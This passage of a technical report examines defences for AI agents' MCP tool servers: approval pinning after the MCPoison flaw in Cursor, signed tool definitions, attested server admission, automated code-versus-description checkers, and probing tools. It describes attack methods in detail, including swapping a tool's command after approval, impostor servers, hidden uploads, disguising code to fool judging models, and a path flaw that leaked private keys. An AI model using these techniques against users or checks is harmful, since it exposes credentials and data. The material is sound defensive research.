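If a host stores an approval without the content that the user approved, it cannot detect later changes to that content. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found this flaw in Cursor and called it MCPoison. Cursor reads a configuration file in each project that names the project's tool servers and gives the command that starts each one. It asked the user to approve an entry once and then recognised it only by its name, so a changed command kept the original approval.

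Programmers often share a project's files through a repository. An attacker who could edit the shared files could add a harmless entry, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace its command. Cursor would run the new command on the colleague's machine without asking, and again each time the colleague opened the project.

Charikov and colleagues at the security company Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), the public record of the vulnerability, lists all earlier versions as affected. The researchers tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, makes Cursor ask the user for approval again.

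In this case the change was in the host's own configuration, not in the tool server's declaration, so the record in the third step of the pinning procedure should include the start command. The command may also run a script stored in the project, which somebody can change without changing the command, so the operator should pin the script as well.

### Signed tool definitions

A digest shows that a declaration has changed but not who changed it. It also doesn't help at the first approval, when the operator has nothing to compare it with. *Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI)*, a design document for an addition to MCP, proposes that a tool's provider sign each version of its definition. The provider signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text.

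1. The provider creates the keys, and clients obtain the public key from a trusted registry or along with the host application.
2. The provider signs the complete definition, which consists of the tool's name, version, description, schema and a list of the permissions it needs.
3. The client checks the signature when it discovers the tool. If the signature is missing or invalid, the client can hide the tool, block it or warn the user.
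4. When the user approves the tool, the client stores the version and either the signature or a digest of the signed definition.
5. In later sessions, a new version number leads to a new request for approval. If the definition has changed but the version number hasn't, the client reports that the integrity check failed.

In the fifth step, if an intruder alters the definition without the private key, the client detects the change because the signature no longer matches. But a dishonest provider has the key and can validly sign a changed definition under the old version number. The client detects this only if it also compares the definition with the one it stored at approval, which amounts to pinning.

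An ETDI signature shows that the provider issued a particular tool definition, but not that the server's code matches it. In one of the ETDI document's examples, the provider of a wallpaper tool quietly changes the server's code so that it also searches the user's documents for financial information and uploads them. The provider can do this without changing the tool's name, version, description, schema or permission list, so the original signature remains valid. The permission list would help if the host ran the tool in isolation and blocked everything not on the list, but a host can't do that with a tool that runs on a remote server.

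The signed fields do not include the server's address either. An impostor could therefore copy a genuine signed definition word for word and offer it from a different server. The signature would still be valid, and the impostor's code would receive the calls.

### Attested admission of servers

Metere's design, called attested tool-server admission, uses a short signed document that describes the server but not its tools. Metere developed the design at the company Enclawed, which wanted its agent to use Google's servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive without giving the model every tool on them. The server publishes the document at a fixed web address, and the host checks it before the first tool call. The document gives the server's identity, publisher, version and *clearance*, which is the most sensitive class of data that the server may handle. It can also list the internet addresses where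 the document is valid.

The operator's software holds a list of trusted public keys and, for each one, the clearances its owner may grant. Enclawed's stricter edition locks this list at startup. The software then applies eight rules in order and refuses the server as soon as one fails.

1. The document is readable and describes an MCP server.
2. It has a signature and names the key that made it.
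3. The key is on the trusted list.
4. The key has not expired.
5. The key's owner may grant the stated clearance.
6. The signature is valid for the document's canonical form.
7. The clearance is high enough. Each level has a numerical rank, and a server at level *s* meets a requirement *r* when rank(*s*) ≥ rank(*r*).
8. If the document lists permitted addresses, the server is at one of them.

Even when these rules are satisfied, the agent can use only the tools the operator has permitted, because the host also checks each requested name against the operator's list. A failed check blocks the connection in the stricter edition, while the open edition issues a warning and lets the host decide whether to continue.

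Metere reports that the software passed all 48 of its automated tests, including 31 with disguised tool names (for example, with lookalike letters or a second command attached) and 12 with invalid documents. In a larger trial, the small language model Llama 3.2 produced 27,025 different tool names and 14,378 forged documents, and the software refused every one. These totals are less impressive than they look, because a host that accepts only exact matches with a short list will refuse every other name, and the model had no private key needed to forge a signature. The most useful result was that the tests exposed a weakness in an earlier version, which did not check a document against the server's address. Metere added the eighth rule to fix this.

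The signer of such a document vouches that a named server may handle data up to a certain level of sensitivity, at the addresses the document lists, if any. The signed text contains no tool names, descriptions or schemas, and no rule compares the stated version with the running software. Metere states that the design does not detect changes after admission and leaves them to a separate monitoring program. The design also has no way yet to withdraw a single document early.

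Google's servers publish no such document, so the software relies on a configuration that Enclawed signed itself, and Google has not committed to anything. The list of permitted tools provides most of the protection in the case that led to the design.

The methods differ in the changes they detect, as the following comparison shows.

| Change after approval | Pinned declaration | ETDI | Attested admission |
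|---|---|---|---|
| The author rewords a description | Detected | Detected | Missed |
| The server adds a tool | Detected, since it has no stored digest | Detected, since the user has not approved it | Blocked, since its name is not on the permitted list |
| Another server offers the same declaration | Missed, unless the operator also pinned the address | Missed | Blocked, if the signed document lists addresses |
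| The author changes only the code | Missed | Missed | Missed |

An operator could sensibly combine a pinned declaration with a list of permitted tools and a pinned address, none of which requires the server author's cooperation. Signatures add evidence about who wrote the declaration, but a signed tool can still leak data.

### How often do servers change?

The value of these comparisons depends partly on how often they find a change. Bharti followed the official MCP registry for 89 days, from 30 April to 28 July 2026, using 120 saved copies that covered 19,099 servers. For each copy, Bharti computed one digest of every server's full registry entry and another of its description alone. This description summarises the server in at most 100 characters. The registry doesn't hold the text that a client receives for each tool.

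About 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days, and the share ranged from 11.4% to 12.3% across three separate 30-day periods. Descriptions changed less often, at 3.3% within 30 days. Three-quarters of the servers never changed their entries during the study, and the most active 5% made 61% of the changes.

Because the same servers keep changing, approvals go out of date more slowly than the daily rate of change implies. On a typical day 1.47% of entries changed. If each change had affected a different server, about 36% would have changed after 30 days, but the true figure is a third of that.

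Bharti ranked servers by their earlier changes and found that re-examining the top 5% would miss most of the servers whose descriptions changed later. The top 5% included only about 20% of the changed servers that already existed at the time of the ranking, and about 10% of all changed servers.

Past changes help predict later ones. Of the servers that changed their description in the first half of the study, 13.8% changed it again in the second half, compared with 2.8% of the others. But only about 5% of servers had any earlier change to rank them by, and roughly half of the later changes came from servers that joined the registry after the ranking. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its digest changes and also checking the whole registry periodically. At the end of the study, rechecking changed descriptions would have meant about 39 checks a day, and a weekly check of the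 whole registry would have added about 2,700 a day.

Kraishan's August 2026 census covers a longer period and more kinds of change. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or addresses. That is about 21% of all 21,643 servers in the registry, reasonably close to Bharti's figures. Kraishan found "silent" changes in 40.6% of the servers with several versions, where the identifiers stayed the same but the meaning or destination changed. "Silent" sounds more alarming than it should, because it includes every rewritten description.

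A change of address is more serious. Kraishan found 370 servers that had kept their registry name while moving their remote service to a different host. Most of these moves were probably routine, as Kraishan says, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security finding. This is only a correlation, and only 56% of the scanner findings in a sample that Kraishan checked by hand were correct. The result is a reason to examine frequently changing servers more closely, but not to assume that their authors are dishonest.

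Neither study measures how often tool declarations change. None of the 72,606 version records in Kraishan's census contains a tool definition, because the registry has no place for one. An operator who wants a history of changes has to collect it by saving each tool list the host fetches.

### The cost of asking again

Strict pinning requires someone to review every edit. If tool declarations changed as often as registry entries, an operator with 20 servers would have to review two or three of them a month, and an organisation with 500 would have to review about 60. The true numbers could be higher or lower. Most changes would be harmless, and a user who has approved a dozen harmless edits will probably read the next one less carefully. An attacker could publish a series of trivial edits to hide a harmful one among them.

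Cursor's rule of asking for approval again after an added space is reasonable for a command that starts programs on a developer's machine, where a wrong approval can be disastrous and entries seldom change. For tool descriptions, the operator can avoid many approval requests without weakening the check by comparing declarations in a consistent canonical form, so that changes in spacing and field order don't cause false alarms. The host can also show only the words that changed, which is quicker to read than the whole declaration.

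The host can postpone the remaining reviews by giving the model the approved description until somebody has read the new one. The user can then keep working, and the operator can review several changes together. This is safe only when the new wording doesn't reflect new behaviour. If `archive_file` now deletes files after 30 days and only the new description includes this, a model given the old one will lack that information. Changes to the schema, the annotations or the stated effects should suspend the tool until the review. Other changes can wait only if a quick look shows that they affect nothing but the wording.

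Bharti's results suggest two further ways to reduce the number of requests. A few servers produce most of the changes, so replacing one or two of them may remove much of the work. An operator who waits a couple of months before adopting a newly published server will also probably have fewer changes to review, because new servers change more often than established ones. Among servers that Bharti could follow for their first ten weeks, the rate fell from about 20 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to about 7 in the tenth.

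## Can the source code be compared with the description?

Pinning a tool's description keeps it fixed even if it is false. The most direct way to find out whether `search_files` only searches is to read its code. A programmer can do this for one server, and two research teams have automated the comparison between code and description and applied it to thousands of servers.

### How DCIChecker works

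Shi and colleagues built DCIChecker to apply their definition of inconsistency to real Python servers. It reads each server's code without running it. The steps below show how it would check `search_files` from the invented server.

1. **Find the registered tools.** DCIChecker looks for four common ways in which Python programmers register a tool, and recovers the tool's name, input schema, description and *entry function*, which is the function that runs first when an agent calls the tool. For `search_files`, it would recover the description "Search local files by name" and the function underneath it.
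2. **Gather the code that the tool can reach.** Starting from the entry function, it follows calls to other functions in the same project, to a depth of three. Suppose the entry function calls `log_query`, which calls `send_log`. DCIChecker would collect all three.
3. **Extract the sensitive calls.** It lists calls that use the network, read environment variables, start other programs or change files, and fills in their arguments where the code fixes them. Here it would record that `send_log` posts data to the author's address.
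4. **Ask whether the description and the code agree.** A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the study, receives the description, the collected code and the seven types of mismatch. It has to judge whether the pair is consistent.
5. **Ask whether they disagree.** The same model receives the same material in a separate request, but this time it has to look for evidence of inconsistency.
6. **Arbitrate.** If the two answers differ, even if only about the type of mismatch, a third request presents both sets of reasons. The model has to decide whether the alleged mismatch is real and significant or merely a quibble.

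In the fourth step, the model might well accept `search_files`, since the tool does search local files by name. The fifth step points the model to the upload, which the description does not cover. The arbitration should then classify the tool as leaking data. In a test with artificial mismatches, DCIChecker detected all 40 cases of this type.

DCIChecker's three-level limit on tracing calls leaves out little of a project's own code. Shi and colleagues traced the calls of 9,975 tools and found that 63.3% needed only the entry function, while 15.4% reached the limit. Only 4.7% of the calls at that limit led to further functions in the project, and 43.3% led to outside libraries, which DCIChecker doesn't read.

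DCIChecker would pass `archive_file` despite its false read-only hint, because the comparison ignores annotations.

### How common are mismatches?

Shi and colleagues extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. Of these tools, 2,170 had no description, which left 17,030 pairs of description and code. DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of the pairs (11.2%) as inconsistent. (The earlier figure of one tool in ten is a share of all 19,200 tools.) Flagged tools appeared on 775 servers, 35% of the total.

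Of the flagged tools, 75.2% had a mismatch in functionality. The most common type was overclaiming, at 35.4% of all cases. One tool was described as requiring the user to confirm each order on a currency exchange, but its code submitted the order immediately. The other 24.8% of flagged tools had undeclared side effects, as `search_files` does. For example, a tool for converting "local" PDF files uploaded them to an outside service.

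The 183 servers with three or more flagged tools made up 8.3% of the total but accounted for 60.3% of all mismatches. On servers with several flagged tools, about two-thirds of those tools had the server's most common type of mismatch. Shi and colleagues suggest this is because developers repeat their habits and reuse templates. An operator who finds one mismatch has reason to check the server's other tools for the same fault before looking elsewhere.

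The number of mismatches is a poor guide to the harm they cause. In *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied *skills*, packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. They built 49 tasks around real contradictions in such packages and had three models attempt the tasks with the original package and with a corrected one. The corrections raised the average score by 0.136 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 0.023 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

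The fault led Haiku to fail in 30% of runs and DeepSeek in 12%. Both models almost always read the faulty package, so the difference came from what they did afterwards. This is reassuring about functions that do less than their descriptions claim, because a capable agent can notice the problem and try another way, but much less so about side effects such as uploads, which an agent can't work around if it never sees them.

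### Why ask the same question twice?

Shi and colleagues tested DCIChecker on 400 real pairs, of which 197 were inconsistent. Two of the team had labelled the pairs by hand, and a third researcher settled disagreements. The team also tested each question on its own. *Precision* is the share of flagged tools that are inconsistent, and *recall* is the share of inconsistent tools that a method flags.

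| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it consistent?" only | 95.88% | 47.21% |
| "Is it inconsistent?" only | 78.80% | 100% |
| Both questions with arbitration | 96.00% | 97.46% |

When the model had to confirm that a description and its code were consistent, it missed more than half of the real mismatches. With the same question, it found 91.79% of the artificial mismatches, which Shi and colleagues had made by altering descriptions and code that matched. Deliberate faults are apparently easier to notice than those developers introduce by accident, so a checker that performs well on artificial examples may do much worse on real servers.

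The percentages correspond to whole numbers of tools, so the arbitration's contribution can be calculated. The first question flagged 97 of the 400 pairs and the second flagged 250. The difference, 153, equals the number of pairs that went to arbitration, so in every dispute only the second question had flagged the pair. The arbitrating model upheld 99 of 104 correct flags and rejected 45 of 49 false ones. The five correct flags it rejected were the only mismatches that DCIChecker missed.

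An operator who asks a language model to review a tool's code should do more than ask whether the description is accurate. Asking it for evidence of a mismatch finds more faults, but somebody then has to sort the real ones from the false alarms.

### How many mismatches did DCIChecker miss?

The recall of 97.46% is correct for the 400 labelled pairs, but it overstates the share of mismatches DCIChecker would find in the whole survey. Shi and colleagues drew half of the sample from tools DCIChecker had flagged and half from tools it had passed, although it flagged only about one in nine tools in the survey. Each passed tool in the sample therefore represents about 76 tools in the survey, while each flagged tool represents fewer than ten.

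The labelling found eight false positives among the 200 flagged tools and five false negatives among the 200 passed tools. The following adjustment uses the counts published by Shi and colleagues but does not appear in their paper.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Tools in the survey | 1,907 | 15,123 |
| Tools in the labelled sample | 200 | 200 |
| Inconsistent tools in the sample | 192 (96%) | 5 (2.5%) |
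| Estimated inconsistent tools in the survey | 1,907 × 0.96 ≈ 1,831 | 15,123 × 0.025 ≈ 378 |

The two estimates in the last row add up to about 2,209 inconsistent tools, which gives

`recall ≈ 1,831 / 2,209 ≈ 83%`

`prevalence ≈ 2,209 / 17,030 ≈ 13%`

By this estimate, DCIChecker missed about one in six mismatches, compared with one in 39 in the sample. Mismatches would also be somewhat more common than the reported 11.2%.

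Five cases are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the share of passed tools that are inconsistent runs from about 0.8% to 5.7%, or from roughly 120 to 870 tools in the survey. Recall could be from 68% to 94%, and prevalence from 11.5% to 16%. These ranges allow for chance in the choice of passed tools but not for mistakes by the people who labelled them. Labelling a few hundred more passed tools would narrow these ranges considerably.

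The same adjustment makes the arbitration look more valuable. In the labelled sample, the second question flagged 50 of the 200 tools that DCIChecker later passed. At that rate, the question on its own would have flagged about 5,700 tools in the survey, a third of the total, and about three in five of those flags would have been false. Its precision was 78.80% in the labelled sample, where nearly half of the tools were inconsistent. The first question's recall would fall slightly, from 47% to about 40%.

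### A second survey with different rules

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 10,240 servers in *Don't believe everything you read*. Their program, MCPDiFF, handles several programming languages and compares each server's code with the server's documentation as a whole.

MCPDiFF parses the code to find which functions call which others. It starts from each function that no other function calls and follows the calls to build complete chains. A language model summarises what each chain does. The model also reads the README (the introductory document in a project's repository) and similar files, and lists the features they describe. MCPDiFF then converts both sets of features into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and measures how similar they are. It ignores features that the documentation describes but the code lacks, because Li and colleagues were looking for concealed behaviour.

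The result is a match level for each server, based on the proportion of its documentation and code that agree.

| Match level | Proportion that agrees | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All | 5,303 |
| Mostly | 80% to 100% | 3,544 |
| Partial | 40% to 80% | 1,079 |
| Rare | Below 40% | 314 |

The two lowest levels together contain 13.6% of the servers. Their share differed between the three marketplaces from which Li and colleagues collected servers.

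| Marketplace | Servers | Full match | Partial or rare match |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP World | 5,819 | 48.8% | 11.3% |
| MCP Market | 3,545 | 50.4% | 22.3% |
| Smithery | 3,357 | 56.6% | 13.6% |

The large gap between marketplaces is at most a reason for an operator to examine servers from MCP Market first. The comparison doesn't adjust for the kinds of server that each marketplace lists. The three totals also add up to more than 10,240, so some servers appear in more than one marketplace, and downloading a server from MCP Market doesn't make its description less accurate.

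A server's popularity is no better a substitute for examining its code. The share of servers classed as rare matches fell from 3.5% among those with fewer than ten GitHub stars to zero among the 19 with at least 10,000. However, 5 of those 19 were partial matches, a higher share than among the least popular servers. This may be because popular projects have more functions, and a README seldom mentions them all.

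Li and colleagues also describe individual servers. The documentation of `longport-mcp` describes access to the programming interface of Longport, a financial service, but omits the functions `submit_order` and `cancel_order`, which can place and cancel real trades. The documentation of `zerops-mcp` describes read-only access to GitHub, but the server's code includes a function, `updateUser`, that changes user information.

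Both omissions could mislead someone who chooses a server by its README. Whether they would also mislead an agent depends on what the server declares when a client connects. If `longport-mcp` registers `submit_order` as a tool with a clear description, an operator can find it just by comparing the tool list with the documentation. If the function isn't registered as a tool, an agent ordinarily can't call it by name, though another tool's code might call it. MCPDiFF doesn't distinguish these cases because it compares the code with the documentation, not with each tool's declaration.

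### Two figures of 13%

After the adjustment above, DCIChecker's results suggest that about 13% of tools are inconsistent, and Li and colleagues report that "around 13%" of servers have substantial mismatches. The agreement is a coincidence, because the two programs counted different things.

| | DCIChecker | MCPDiFF |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One tool | One server |
| Text compared with the code | The name, schema and description that the model reads | The README and similar files |
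| Described features missing from the code | Count as mismatches | Ignored |
| Threshold | One significant mismatch | Less than 80% agreement |
| Languages | Python | Several |

The threshold matters most for safety. Suppose a server's documentation covers 19 of the 20 features in its code and omits only a secret upload. The server would score 95% on MCPDiFF and count as mostly matching, while DCIChecker would ideally flag the tool that performs the upload. Conversely, a developer who leaves half of the harmless helper functions out of the README would get a poor MCPDiFF score without deceiving any agent.

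The two surveys still disagree when results are counted by server, since DCIChecker flagged at least one tool on 35% of servers. Li and colleagues give no precision or recall for MCPDiFF, so its results can't be corrected for errors as DCIChecker's can. Shi and colleagues reimplemented MCPDiFF from its published description, and their version found 90 of the 197 inconsistent tools in their labelled sample. That comparison favours DCIChecker. Nearly all of the 197 tools were in the sample only because DCIChecker had flagged them, so mismatches that MCPDiFF could find but DCIChecker couldn't had little chance of being included.

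DCIChecker's approach is more useful to an operator checking a particular tool, because it examines the text that will influence the agent. MCPDiFF is better for finding undocumented functions anywhere in a project, including those that no tool description mentions.

### Code that nobody can read

Neither program can examine the code that runs on a remote server, and there are many such servers. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that Censys, which scans the internet, had identified more than 21,000 publicly accessible MCP endpoints by May 2026.

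The share of listings with usable source code varies greatly between marketplaces. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, looked for usable code repositories behind 414,733 listings in 17 marketplaces. They found one for 89% of the listings, but for only 2,906 (28%) of Smithery's 10,338. The high rate of full matches for Smithery in MCPDiFF's survey can therefore apply only to servers with readable code, which may be a minority of its catalogue.

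Publishing the code also doesn't help if the checker can't find the tools in it. Tang and colleagues needed 56 patterns to find registered tools in the seven most common languages. Python accounts for 43% of the servers in those languages, so most servers are outside DCIChecker's scope. Even in Python, a developer could register a tool in a way that DCIChecker's four patterns don't cover. The operator can detect this by comparing the tools the checker found with the live tool list. Any tool that appears only on the live list has not been checked.

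Even a local server may run code that differs from its public repository, because the author can upload a package that doesn't match it. The operator should therefore give the checker the installed files and pin that package.

### Behaviour that is not in the tool's own code

A tool's author can hide a side effect by moving a few lines of code into a library. If `search_files` called a function in an outside library to find the files, and that function uploaded the query, DCIChecker would collect only the call, and the library's name might not reveal the upload. A reader could extend the search to every library, but each one may depend on others, and there is soon too much code to compare with a one-sentence description.

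Libraries can also cause problems when nobody is being dishonest. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in `git_add`, a tool on Anthropic's server for the version-control program Git. The tool stages files, which means it prepares them to be saved to a project's history. Its code passed the list of files to a library called GitPython, which did not check that they were inside the project. An attacker who could influence the tool's arguments could make it stage a private key from elsewhere on the user's machine, and a second tool, `git_diff_staged`, would then return the key's contents. Anthropic's server now passes the files to Git's own command-line program, which rejects paths outside the project.

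Reading the code helped in this case, because the tool's function visibly lacked a check on the paths. A reader still had to know how GitPython behaves to tell whether the omission mattered. Huang and colleagues point out that agreement between description and code doesn't show that an action is authorised, because a tool can be described as staging local files without any statement of which folders are allowed. `git_add` did stage files, but an attacker could still use it to expose a private key.

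Configuration can change a tool's behaviour without changing the code. Huang and colleagues define a tool's permitted effects for a particular deployment, which includes the server's version, its launch settings and the folder it is supposed to work in. A file tool that is harmless when its settings confine it to one project may be dangerous when they give it access to the whole disk.

In the invented server, `send_log` might read its destination from an environment variable, a setting that the user's system supplies when the program starts. DCIChecker uses a placeholder for any argument that the code doesn't fix, so the model would be shown an upload to an unknown address. It could still flag the undeclared upload, but it couldn't tell whether the query goes to the user's own log or to a stranger. Of the 7,562 sensitive calls that DCIChecker recorded, 2,653 read environment variables. An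 operator should give the checker the actual settings along with the code, and repeat the check if the settings change.

### Errors by the judging model

The language model may misjudge the code even when it has all the relevant parts. Meng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SkillConsist* on 633 agent skills that people had reviewed. They gave DeepSeek-V4 Pro all of a package's files and asked it to report inconsistencies. It recognised 75% of the inconsistent packages in one part of the test set, with a precision of 54%, and 66% in the other, with a precision of 72%. A search for relevant passages raised recall on both parts but lowered precision.

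Their own program, SkillConsist, first separates what a package claims from what it does, then matches related steps on the two sides. It recognised 89% of the inconsistent packages with a precision of 87%, but found only 58% of the particular faults that the reviewers had marked. In 160 of the 185 cases it missed, the program had retrieved the necessary evidence but failed to connect it, so giving a model more code to read wouldn't have fixed most of these errors.

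Meng and colleagues left DCIChecker out of their comparison because they could find no public implementation. Skills also mix instructions with code, which may make them harder to judge than MCP tools. These results therefore don't contradict DCIChecker's, but they suggest that its accuracy might not carry over to other material or another model. When Meng and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V4 Pro with the smaller Flash version in their own program, the program's recall on the larger part of the test set fell from 87% to 57%.

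A dishonest author can try to exploit such errors. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026), which describes another checker for skills, assumes that its program-analysis component is reliable only for the patterns it was built to recognise. An author who knows those patterns can write an upload in an unusual form. The judging model also reads text by the author, including code comments, so the author could claim in a comment that the upload is a standard part of searching. Shi and colleagues did not design either of their labelled test sets to fool DCIChecker, so its recall is probably lower for deliberately disguised mismatches than the recall they measured for ordinary ones.

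How a checker reports missing evidence affects how safely an operator can use it. SkillConsist keeps "unknown" separate from "consistent", and reports that something is missing only after searching everywhere relevant. When Meng and colleagues removed this search requirement, false reports of particular faults rose from 278 to 5,039. Counting every unresolved comparison as a pass would be the opposite error. If `search_files` sends the user's query to a library that the checker can't read, the result should be "unknown", and the operator should treat the tool as unchecked.

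## What can test calls show about a tool's behaviour?

Test calls work even when a tool's code runs on a remote server, where outsiders can't inspect the code and compare it with the tool's description. A *probe* is a call that a tester makes to observe a tool, not to do the user's task. To interpret the response, the tester needs some idea of what a correct one would look like. Once somebody has examined and approved a tool, its responses at that time can serve as a *reference*, a trusted record to compare later responses with. On first contact with a server, no such record exists, so the tester needs another standard.

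### Testing on first contact

Suppose an operator wants to test `search_files` from the invented server before an agent uses it. The server runs on the user's machine, so the operator can start it in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with its own files and a monitored network connection. The operator fills the sandbox with 20 made-up files, three of which have "invoice" in their names.

If a tester creates a folder in which only three files contain the word "invoice", a search for that word should return exactly those three. Checking results against known answers gives the best evidence that a tool does its job, but the tester has to control the data or have another source for it. To check a weather tool, the tester would need a second weather service, and wouldn't know which one to believe if they disagreed.

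A tester who doesn't know the correct answer to any single call can still check whether the answers to several calls are consistent. For example, the tester probably doesn't know how many files on a disk have "report" in the name. But if the tool matches names literally, every result for "annual report" should also appear among the results for "report", and adding one file called "report" should add exactly one result. If either check fails, at least one answer is wrong, but the tester can't tell which from the failure alone. A tool that makes the same mistake every time, such as always skipping one folder, can still pass both checks.

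Schema validation is easier to automate. The host can check every response against the tool's output schema, and the tester can send arguments that violate the input schema, which the server should reject. Schema checks would miss a correctly formatted list of the wrong files.

None of these tests would reveal the upload by `search_files`. To find it, the operator has to record which files and network addresses the server accesses in the sandbox during each probe. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) describes a related framework that runs different versions of a server, records the protocol messages and checks the resulting behaviour with objective tests. If the server is remote, the operator can see only its responses.

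The tester also has to decide how many probes to send. Suppose a tool answers wrongly on 5% of inputs, and the tester picks inputs at random and can recognise a wrong answer. Each probe has a 95% chance of missing the fault, so *m* independent probes all miss it with probability 0.95^m. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer, the tester needs

`0.95^m ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4`

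or 59 probes. Ten probes would find the fault only about 40% of the time, and a fault on 1% of inputs would take 299. The percentage refers to the inputs that the tester draws from. If `search_files` fails only on Arabic file names and the tester uses only English ones, no number of probes will find the fault.

### ToolFuzz and its successors

Writing test questions by hand for every tool is slow. In *ToolFuzz*, Milev, Balunović and colleagues (2025) automated both writing the questions and judging the answers. Their method adapts *fuzzing*, in which a program generates many inputs to find ones that make software fail. They tested 32 public tools from LangChain, a popular kit for building agents, and 35 they wrote themselves.

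ToolFuzz looks for crashes and wrong answers. To find crashes, it analyses how a tool's code handles its arguments and generates inputs with a suitable structure. A language model then turns each input that crashes the tool into a plausible user request, and ToolFuzz keeps the request if it also makes an agent crash the tool. In one example, a map-search tool fails on queries of 100 characters or more, a limit its description doesn't mention.

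ToolFuzz looks for wrong answers by generating groups of requests with the same meaning, such as "Find grocery store near San Jose" and "Find supermarket near SJ USA". It reports a problem only if a group fails all three of the following checks.

1. The agent sends the tool the same arguments for every wording.
2. The tool returns the same output for every wording.
3. The agent's answer resembles the one that a language model gives most often without the tool.

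The map tool returned ten shops for one of four such wordings and none for the other three.

Milev and colleagues inspected all 1,156 requests that ToolFuzz reported as producing wrong answers. They confirmed 622 and rejected 534, so 46% were false alarms. Having GPT-4o write the requests and judge the answers was far less accurate, with 11 correct reports and 113 false ones. Crashes can be detected without judging whether an answer is right. ToolFuzz found 41 distinct crashes with 3,297 requests, while GPT-4o took 28,824 requests to find 38.

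Many of the faults were omissions in the tool's description. For example, a user asked an agent for cancer papers from 2020, but the agent's tool for searching PubMed, a medical database, returned a paper from September 2024. PubMed can filter by date, but the tool's description didn't explain how. After Milev and colleagues added the missing syntax, the agent found a paper from 2020.

ToolFuzz is useful to a developer who can review its reports, but an operator who blocked every tool it reported would often be wrong to do so. ToolFuzz would also work poorly on `search_files`. A language model has no information about which files are on the user's disk, so the third check would have no sensible answer to compare with. ToolFuzz also doesn't test for side effects such as the upload.

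Later programs mostly look for security faults. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) mentions mcp-sec-audit, which combines rules for reading source code with fuzzing in a sandbox, and ChainFuzzer, which tests multi-tool workflows. *MCPGuard* (2026) looks for places where the MCP development kits depart from the protocol. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two programs that send probes to MCP servers. FlowGuard sends valid calls to gather evidence of vulnerabilities, and stops when another round adds nothing useful. MCPShield generates calls from a tool's declaration and checks whether the tool behaves as declared. Of these programs, MCPShield comes closest to what an operator needs when first connecting to a server.

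### Probing servers on the public internet

In *Exposed by Design*, Nicolás Padilla, an independent security researcher, made test calls to live servers that belonged to other people. Padilla collected addresses from eleven public sources in four rounds during July 2026, and counted an address as an MCP server if it completed the protocol's handshake. Of the 640 servers found this way, 414 responded well enough for the full set of tests.

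Padilla's testing program, Corvus, has 34 modules. Thirteen examine what a server declares, and 21 interact with the server. One module lists the tools twice to see whether their definitions change within a session. Others put database or shell commands into ordinary arguments, or ask a tool to fetch an internal address where cloud providers keep credentials. Padilla left out tests that might overload a server.

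The tests found 68 vulnerabilities that Padilla checked by hand and reported to the developers. One was in a document-search tool on the server `lectorium-corpus-mcp`. Corvus sent it a query containing a database condition that is always true, and the response was much larger than for a normal query. A tool that treated the query as plain text would have found few documents or none, so the large response showed that the database had executed the condition. Padilla could establish this by comparing the two responses, without knowing the correct answer to either query.

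The evidence for another case is less complete. A tool on the server `epwforge` took 11.9 seconds to respond when Corvus asked it to fetch the internal cloud address, compared with 0.3 seconds for a baseline call. Padilla concludes that the server could reach the address and therefore the credentials. The delay is good evidence that the server tried to connect, but a connection attempt that timed out could have caused the same delay.

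Corvus's counts are less reliable than the 68 checked cases. It found signs of tool poisoning on 47 servers and of command injection on 38, but Padilla has not measured how often each module is right. Its count of 687 tools that offer to run shell commands without asking for a login comes from tool names and descriptions, not from test calls. Only one person reviewed the checked cases, which concern vulnerabilities. A vulnerability need not involve a mismatch, as the flaw in `git_add` shows.

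Test results for such servers may not stay useful for long. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 were unreachable three days later.

### Comparing responses with a trusted record

An operator who has approved a tool can use much more demanding tests, because the tool's earlier responses show what to expect. Chen and colleagues developed ProbeID to detect impostors, which have the same name, schema and description as the approved tool but behave differently. Pinning the declaration therefore can't expose them. ProbeID runs its first two steps when the operator approves a tool, and the rest when an agent is about to use it.

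1. **Generate probes.** ProbeID uses the input schema to generate valid calls. They include extreme values, the permitted options, and calls with and without optional arguments.
2. **Record the reference.** It sends these calls to the trusted tool and stores them with the responses in a bank.
3. **Draw a secret sample.** It picks *m* probes from the bank at random and sends them to every candidate, meaning every tool that might be the approved one. It no longer needs access to the original tool.
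4. **Remove volatile fields.** It deletes fields that normally differ between calls, such as timestamps and request identifiers, sorts the remaining fields and rounds numbers to six decimal places. The stored responses have already had the same treatment.
5. **Measure the distance.** It gives each response a distance from the reference between 0 (identical) and 1, and averages the distances for each candidate.
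6. **Select or abstain.** It selects the candidate with the smallest average distance. It *abstains*, or declines to choose, if even that candidate is too far from the reference or if the runner-up is almost as close.

The distance gives partial credit when an output matches the reference only in part. Suppose `search_files` returns a count and a list of paths. The reference and a candidate both have a count of 2 and the same first path, but their second paths differ. The count contributes 0, and the list contributes 1/2 because one of its two paths differs. The average over the two fields is 0.25. A missing field would contribute 1.

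ProbeID also compares whether the call succeeded and any change of state that it can observe. It combines the three distances as follows.

`d = 1 − (1 − d_output)(1 − d_status)(1 − d_state)`

If status and state match, *d* stays at 0.25. If the candidate returned an error where the reference returned success, *d* would be 1. Exact comparison is a simpler alternative that gives any difference a distance of 1.

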